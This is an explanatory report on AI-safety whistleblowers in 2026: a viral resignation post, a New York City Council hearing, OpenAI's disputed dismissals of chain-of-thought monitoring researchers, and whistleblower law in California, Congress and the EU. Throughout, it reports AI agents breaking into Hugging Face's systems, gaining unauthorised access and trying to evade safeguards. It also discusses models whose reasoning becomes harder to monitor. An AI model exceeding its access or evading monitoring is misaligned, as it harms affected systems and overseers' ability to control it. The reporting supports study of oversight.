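Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day and 169 million by 13 September. Leike's complaint about OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter reached about a million in its first 48 hours. These figures come from Axios, paddo and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. X counts a view when it displays a post to someone, even if they don't read it, but this cannot explain such a wide gap.

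Coxon's rank does not explain the attention his resignation received. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher", whereas Leike had led a team, Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton was among the most honoured scientists in the field when he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers. Anthropic's reputation for caution made Coxon's exit more striking, but Sharma, who held a more senior job there, had left seven months earlier.

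Lichtenberg calls Leike's message nearly identical to Coxon's, but their wording differs more than that suggests. Leike complained about management priorities, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Coxon wrote plainly about the reader's own death, and Keck and Sikkink would have recognised the appeal of bodily harm and a named culprit.

Hubinger's reply drew more attention to the story and gave journalists a reason to keep covering it. The story was probably already spreading by then, since Computertrends reports tens of millions of views within hours and Hubinger replied only the next day.

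Lichtenberg's own explanation is public anger about data centres. Polls showed opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who already distrusted the industry would have been more willing to share an insider's accusation. But people worried about electricity prices do not necessarily fear extinction, and the polls cannot show that the same people shared the post.

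The July incidents are a serious alternative explanation. PBS recounts that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that about a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earlier resignations in Lichtenberg's comparison all came before July. When Sharma warned of peril, his readers had no such event to connect with the warning, whereas Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack as a warning shot.

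"Pacing the Frontier" appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and its many signatories were far more senior than Coxon, but Lichtenberg counts it among the earlier episodes that produced no comparable political response. The comparison with Coxon is imperfect, because people are less likely to share a cautious joint request than one man's accusation against his employers. It still suggests that the incidents made the public receptive but did not determine which warning would spread.

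They explain politicians' reaction rather better. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask about the Hugging Face breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports of other attempts by its agents to evade safeguards. Coxon's post gave the senators an occasion to write, but they did not need to believe him because both asked about events that OpenAI or the press had already documented.

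Chance may explain the rest of the difference between Coxon's audience and Sharma's. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, and each new believer repeats it. An accident of timing can start a cascade, which can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. Coxon's larger audience is therefore no reason to find him more credible than Sharma.

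### The New York City hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the invitation of its speaker, Julie Menin, who was promoting a package of AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, joined by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative. SpaceX's AI unit did not appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce the subpoena against it. By contrast, no one from OpenAI was at the 2024 Senate hearing to respond to Saunders.

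Coxon now gave his own forecast, saying it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control" of AI on the current path. He said this could end in extinction, but gave no odds for that. He also told the council that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet", and that developers could neither prevent models from forming their own goals nor reliably stop them from acting on those goals. This technical judgement is broader than Hubinger's. Hubinger had written that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, but he thought the danger from present models was low.

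Coxon cited the July incident as evidence. He said companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", which works for a photo-sharing app but not for this technology. The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports his warning that if companies wait for things to break, something like the Hugging Face intrusion will probably happen again with much more capable systems. The incident supports the claim that OpenAI had lost control of particular models for a time. Whether this leads to humanity losing control for good depends on how capable later systems become and how much the companies learn in between.

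Turner told the council that "we are racing to build and grow our own adversary here at home", meaning misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In a Guardian essay three weeks earlier, he had argued that nobody can reliably give a new model its designer's priorities, and that companies "cannot slow down alone". Kokotajlo also warned of danger if nobody reined in the race, according to Dugan, who covered the hearing for the Wall Street Journal.

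Menin asked the companies to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said that she did not know and that it did not matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". The Indian Express quotes her as adding that OpenAI should not train a model unless it can make an extremely strong case for keeping it under human control. Her answer was useful because it stated a standard, and anyone can now ask OpenAI to publish that case before its next large training run.

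She was less forthcoming about the researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether they were dismissed for sharing information, but that OpenAI's policies protect employees who report safety concerns.

Menin also brought up Sam Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, said that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that state and local governments had a role.

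The council had several measures before it:

- Whistleblowers would receive a share of the fines or penalties that the authorities recover from AI companies after a reported violation.
- People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in certain circumstances.
- Some systems would need approval from an independent third party before companies could deploy them in the city.
- Companies would have to disclose information about their AI tools.
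- The city would have a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems.

The first proposal would give insiders a financial reason to report evidence of a violation. It would have paid Coxon nothing for his September posts, because he didn't report a violation. He said a kill switch might help in the short term but would not be enough, and asked instead for "some kind of slowdown" in frontier model development. A city can set conditions for systems that companies deploy there, but it has little power over how they train models elsewhere. Menin hoped the bills would push Congress and other governments to act.

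All the measures were still proposals on 5 October. Each needed a majority of the council before it could go to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who could sign or veto it.

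## Disputed dismissals at OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

At a hearing in New York, Julie Menin questioned OpenAI about three safety researchers who had lost their jobs days earlier. At least twice before, OpenAI had dismissed someone who had warned it about safety or security. Each time, the company gave a reason other than the warning, and the person rejected that reason.

### Two earlier cases

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, which relied on reporting by The Information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but Silicon could not identify the information allegedly leaked.

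Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi summarised the interview and warned that it was only one side of the story. Aschenbrenner said he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign. He said he had also written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity and got no response. After a major security incident, he said, he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI admonished him for it.

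He told Patel that the alleged leak was a planning document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of just warning him. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

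If Aschenbrenner's account of the document is right, he and OpenAI agree that he sent something to outsiders. They disagree about whether it contained secrets and whether OpenAI would have dismissed a less troublesome employee for sending it.

In the second case, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a press release by the campaign group Demand Progress based on a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal also reported that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

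Demand Progress wrote that OpenAI fired her "after" she gave her warnings. The order of events is correct, but the wording could lead readers to assume that the warnings caused the dismissal. An outsider would need to see the colleague's complaint to test that assumption, and would also need to know how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against people who had not opposed a product.

### Three researchers and their outside contacts

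The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the autumn of 2026 are much better documented. All three worked on keeping advanced models open to human inspection. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that the model intends to cheat or evade control. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a position paper urging companies to preserve this ability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

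Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe what they did at the company:

- Korbak, formerly of Anthropic, studied why the chains of thought of OpenAI's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical point of contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, when it investigated the Hugging Face breach.
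- Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for misaligned behaviour. At OpenAI he worked on similar tests and helped to investigate the breach.
- Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing" that the July staff letter took up.

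*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. That summer, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

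By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt, after OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

Greenblatt was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the breach, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's internal Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging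 app.

### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", but said he was concerned about an industry race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

OpenAI's security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out.

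OpenAI fired the researchers between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, though no published account gives the exact day. The researchers wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company used the same words on 9 October, which points to the week beginning 28 September. Common Dreams reported the dismissals on 1 October. The phone inspections must have taken place in the week before.

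Each of the three says that OpenAI gave a reason orally:

- It told Korbak that he had communicated with METR in the wrong way. He says he got no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).
- It told Balesni that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
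- It told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her work and had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove it. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, and she says she reported it at once.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's answers

On 8 October the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Most of it concerned the company's future conduct. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, to keep its frontier models monitorable, and to let its safety researchers go on talking openly with outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations.

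They denied being the source of The Information's story. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms at the time, and that if normal conduct could suddenly become grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

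OpenAI at first said only that three people had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Its research leaders gave a longer answer on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said they forgave mistakes made in good faith and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the researchers that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

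OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself.

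| Subject | Agreed | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contacts | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR. He also used Signal to communicate with Greenblatt. | Whether the researchers broke clear rules or followed normal practice | What the messages said, and what the written rules allowed |
| Secrets | OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about model design. | Whether any of the three gave confidential information to an outsider | Which information OpenAI believes they mishandled, and who spoke to The Information |
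| The executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox. | Whether her use of it justified dismissal | What OpenAI objected to, if not the access itself |
| Earlier conduct | OpenAI dismissed all three at the same time. | Whether they had repeatedly broken policy | The number, dates and nature of the alleged violations |
| Motive | The three had argued for monitorable models and outside scrutiny. | Whether that advocacy contributed to the dismissals | Who made the decision, and what happened to the others whom security staff questioned |

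### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI has good reason to guard the design of its models. A competitor who learns which technique made a model more capable may save months of research, even without seeing any code. Even when Anthropic agreed to give METR staff much the same access as its own employees, it told employees not to share model architectures with them, because the risk of a leak was too high. A company can therefore welcome outside evaluators and still treat an unauthorised conversation about architecture as a serious breach.

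Theft by employees is also a concern for OpenAI. In October it alleged that a worker who had returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files about unreleased devices to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation found no confidential OpenAI information. The dispute has no known connection with the three researchers.

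Some of OpenAI's critics had demanded stricter security themselves. Aschenbrenner called the company's defences weak in a memo, and William Saunders told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could once have stolen its best models. A company that takes those warnings seriously has to investigate leaks, and disappearing messages make that harder because investigators cannot establish what people shared. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. He has a point, since someone who steals a phone cannot read deleted messages, but the deletion also deprives an innocent employee of the best evidence in his favour.

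OpenAI's most serious claim is that the three broke the rules repeatedly. If that is true, their letter leaves out the conduct that mattered most. thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that a company with good grounds for a dismissal may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish them. Employment records are private, and a full explanation could reveal the secret the company was trying to protect.

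Those reasons explain why OpenAI has told the public so little, but not why it gave the researchers nothing in writing, since they presumably already know any secret they mishandled. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns and predicted that it would not. A company that expects a lawsuit may prudently prefer to write down as little as possible, but that leaves outsiders unable to check OpenAI's claim of repeated violations.

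### Questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". The label fits Balesni reasonably well in its broad sense, because he says he took his concern about opaque models to a board member. Whether the law would protect him depends on the statute.

Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, reports that the lawmakers put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wrote that Altman should promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and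 should keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They cited press reports of staff warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

The question about other dismissals may be the most useful of these, since the answer could show whether OpenAI applies its rules consistently. But the lawmakers could not force the company to reply. Casar had already written to OpenAI about the breach in August. According to a follow-up letter from his office, OpenAI responded by citing a conference presentation, a blog post and reports by the company and outside researchers. Such public documents would not answer a question about personnel.

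By early December, no reply to the October letter and no lawsuit over the dismissals had become public, though OpenAI may have answered the letter privately. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November, but The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a complaint about the escaped agents, based on public nuisance and unfair competition law. Bonta also accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

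Democrats will have more power to press the question once they take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. They will then be able to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

To show retaliation, a dismissed employee has to connect the dismissal to a concern they raised. The order of events seldom settles this for people who work on safety, because raising concerns is part of their job, and almost any safety researcher who is dismissed will have recently criticised something.

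The timing of the 2026 case fits both accounts. Balesni circulated his proposal in August and OpenAI dismissed him at the end of September, as one would expect if the company wanted to get rid of him. But The Information published its story on 1 September, so one would expect the same timing from a genuine leak investigation.

An employer can have more than one motive. OpenAI might have found a real violation and welcomed the chance to remove a critic, or it might have punished a small violation harshly because the person was a critic. The statutes that might apply differ on how much retaliation must have contributed to the dismissal. Even under a test that favors the employee, someone has to determine what a few executives were thinking.

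Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and then that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. The company had tolerated open criticism from him for some time. Wang's support for the July letter is unlikely to have been the reason for dismissal, because the researchers count 394 OpenAI employees who signed it, and Pachocki was one of them.

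Comparing these three with other employees would reveal more than the dates do. OpenAI's investigators questioned other people too. If several of them had also used disappearing messages, and those who had not argued for outside scrutiny kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. If OpenAI had instead dismissed people for similar conduct even though they had no record of criticism, its account would be much more believable. The company has the records that could settle this, but the researchers do not.

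A dismissal is even harder to judge when the employer doesn't put its reasons in writing. A dismissal letter would commit the employer to one dated explanation that the employee could challenge. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email, yet the spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem. The two statements may be compatible, because OpenAI might have objected to something Wang did with a message, but a shifting explanation can also be a sign of pretext. Without a document from the day of the dismissal, outsiders have to rely on people's memories of a short and upsetting meeting.

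In this case, the work also made it hard to tell duty from misconduct. Greenblatt was a METR contractor, the author of a proposal that Balesni supported, and the person OpenAI suspected of leaking. Depending on its contents, a message to him could be authorised help with an investigation, legitimate debate about policy or a breach of confidence. He denies giving confidential information to The Information's reporters, and METR has since hired him.

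Removing the secrets first, as Balesni says he did, does not fully solve the problem. Safety researchers worry when a new design shows less of a model's reasoning, but that may also be the detail a competitor would most like to know. Two honest people could disagree about whether a sentence about this was a warning or a leak. With clear written rules, employees would at least know in advance how the company would classify it.

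### Fear among colleagues

The researchers say the dismissals have frightened the remaining staff. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three researchers. She described the message to everyone still at OpenAI as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

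This evidence is thin because it consists of second-hand reports from three people in a dispute with the company, and none of the colleagues they describe has confirmed it by name. Former employees such as Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry have criticised the dismissals publicly, but they no longer work at OpenAI and cannot speak for current employees. thezvi noticed that nobody at the company had commented. Fear, a lawyer's instruction to stay quiet, or a belief that the company was right would each explain the silence.

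The claim is still plausible, because employees could worry without knowing why OpenAI dismissed the three. It would be enough to know that OpenAI inspected their phones, that they had worked with outside evaluators, and that nobody has explained what they did wrong. OpenAI could test the claim by comparing how many concerns staff raised, or how often they contacted outside evaluators, before and after September, but it has published neither figure.

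On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company, although the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors are also allowed to talk to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, which gives some staff an approved way to speak to outsiders.

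Under the terms, Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. thezvi considers the arrangement valuable but weaker than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Some of OpenAI's former safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

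## What the law protects in California, in Washington and in the European Union

OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 was largely about what they had told people outside the company. No US statute written for AI protects such conversations. Before 2026, few laws would have protected the researchers even if they had given the same warning to a government official, unless they believed the company had broken a law.

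### The gap in US law

American employers can generally dismiss a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, and Congress has tended to write these laws one industry at a time. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the financial crisis of 2008. Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI.

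Employees of AI companies can still use other laws where they apply. Dodd-Frank may protect an engineer who tells the SEC that her company misled investors about its safety work, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects her if she reports a breach of any law. Under either law, she must reasonably believe that the company broke a rule.

Few rules govern how a company tests or monitors a model before release, so serious failures in testing or monitoring may be lawful. Sayidali and colleagues give the Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee if she had foreseen that a model could escape its test environment and warned a government body.

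Congress has previously protected warnings about dangers that break no law, but mainly for federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who tests AI models for a federal agency therefore has a right that an engineer doing the same work at OpenAI lacks. New York gives private-sector workers similar protection, but most states protect only reports of illegal conduct.

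An example shows what each law does and doesn't cover. A researcher in San Francisco works on monitoring at a large frontier developer. She believes the company records too little of its newest, unreleased model's activity to notice if the model began to evade control. No law requires better monitoring. She tells her manager, but nothing changes. She then tells a regulator, later an outside evaluator such as METR, and finally a journalist. In 2025 the company could probably have lawfully fired her after any of these conversations.

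### California's SB 53

California changed part of this with SB 53, the narrower successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026 and bind frontier developers, which the law defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI in January 2026 as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Anthropic had nonetheless published a framework to comply with the law in December 2025.

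The law helps employees partly by giving companies new duties, so there are more violations to report. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Breaking any of these rules violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, including someone in sales or accounting. LawAI notes that employees can now safely tell the government that a company's published account of its safety work is wrong.

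SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only if they come from a "covered employee". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition, an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property.
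- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI finds the boundary of this group unclear. The group could be read to include everyone who works on information security, since they help prevent theft of model weights, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. An employee may not learn which reading is right until a court decides her case.

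The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however much damage it does.

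Under Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a covered employee may report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The section also forbids a developer to make or enforce any contract that prevents these disclosures. OpenAI could therefore no longer use a confidentiality clause like the one in its 2024 exit papers to stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general.

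A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel. It must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and every quarter it must share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. OpenAI's policy relies on Compliance or other staff to forward anonymous reports to the board, so SB 53 gives employees a firmer route to the board for these dangers. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. LawAI also warns that companies may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

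If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. These rules help most when the employer had mixed motives. While the case continues, a court can also grant a temporary order, which may get her job back, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, though the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees.

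California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, while other violations of SB 53 carry penalties of up to $1 million. The whistleblower fine is tiny for a company with revenue of $500 million a year, which takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Such a company has more reason to fear a lawsuit from the employee.

Protecting a whistleblower also does not guarantee that anyone will act on the warning. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear powers to make a company change its conduct.

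Outsiders cannot easily tell how often employees have used the new rules, because companies report internal disclosures to their directors and do not have to publish a count. By early December, the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers had not led to a public claim under the rules.

### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (AIWPA, 2025), which Senator Charles Grassley introduced with five co-sponsors from both parties, would protect more people and more kinds of warning. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it isn't limited to frontier developers, so it could protect someone who works on AI at a bank or a hospital.

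The bill protects disclosures about an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. It also protects disclosures about an "AI violation", which includes any breach of federal law connected with AI and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A whistleblower who is mistaken is still protected if her belief is reasonable.

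The danger clause sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues report that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. But the clause also depends on how the company responded to the danger. A company could argue that an employee who went to a regulator before managers had time to act was not reporting a failure. The other part of the definition covers only federal law, so someone who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to either show a substantial danger as well or rely on California law.

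Under the AIWPA, a person could speak to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to address the problem. If the bill had been law in September 2024, it would have covered William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who told a Senate subcommittee about weak security at the company.

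Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, following procedures from aviation whistleblower law. The burden of proof would be much the same as in California. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs.

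The six-year time limit highlighted in The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies only to lawsuits. A worker must first file a complaint with the department, and the aviation statute allows 90 days for that. The AIWPA sets no other deadline for the complaint, so a worker who spent four months looking for another job before calling a lawyer could lose her claim.

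Under the AIWPA, no agreement, policy or condition of employment could waive a worker's rights under the bill, and no agreement could force her into arbitration before she sought relief. Two terms in the exit papers OpenAI used in 2024, a waiver of retaliation claims and a requirement to settle disputes in private arbitration, therefore could not have blocked a claim under the bill. SB 53's whistleblower section contains no rule on arbitration.

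However, the AIWPA would not stop a company from putting an intimidating secrecy clause into a contract. Someone who reads such a clause may stay silent because they don't know a court would not enforce it. AIWI therefore proposes a ban, modelled on the SEC rule that OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers relied on, on agreements that impede or discourage reporting.

### Stalled in Congress

The Senate bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to its chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. By 26 November 2026 that committee had not held a markup, where members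 debate and amend a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A larger package of AI proposals that includes support for whistleblowers had not reached that stage either.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In late September Grassley tried to get the AIWPA through the Senate by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if no senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how senators of both parties blocked bill after bill in this way before the election, including one on children's safety online. Grassley's attempt also failed. The Legal 500 reports the failure but doesn't name an objector or an objection, and it still listed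 the bill as pending on 5 November. The failure is weak evidence of how much opposition the bill faces, because one senator is enough to block it.

If the AIWPA has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors would have to introduce it again. By then, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the House version, will be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

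Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, but the law firm's summary doesn't specify who would qualify, what they could report or what would happen to a company that retaliated. The draft would also require outside evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and report certain imminent risks to it within 72 hours. An evaluator who learned of a danger from an employee might therefore have to report it. The whistleblower terms would determine whether the employee was protected for telling the evaluator.

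Anthropic's draft and the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would both override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This could weaken SB 53 even if Congress left SB 53's ban on retaliation in place. Most employees are protected only when they report a violation, so if a federal law removed California's disclosure duties, fewer of their reports would be protected. Equivalent federal duties would largely solve the problem, because section 1102.5 also protects employees who report violations of federal law. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal law would.

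### The European Union

The European Union's general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act, and this protection has applied since 2 August 2026. Each member state implements the directive through its own legislation, so procedures and penalties differ by country.

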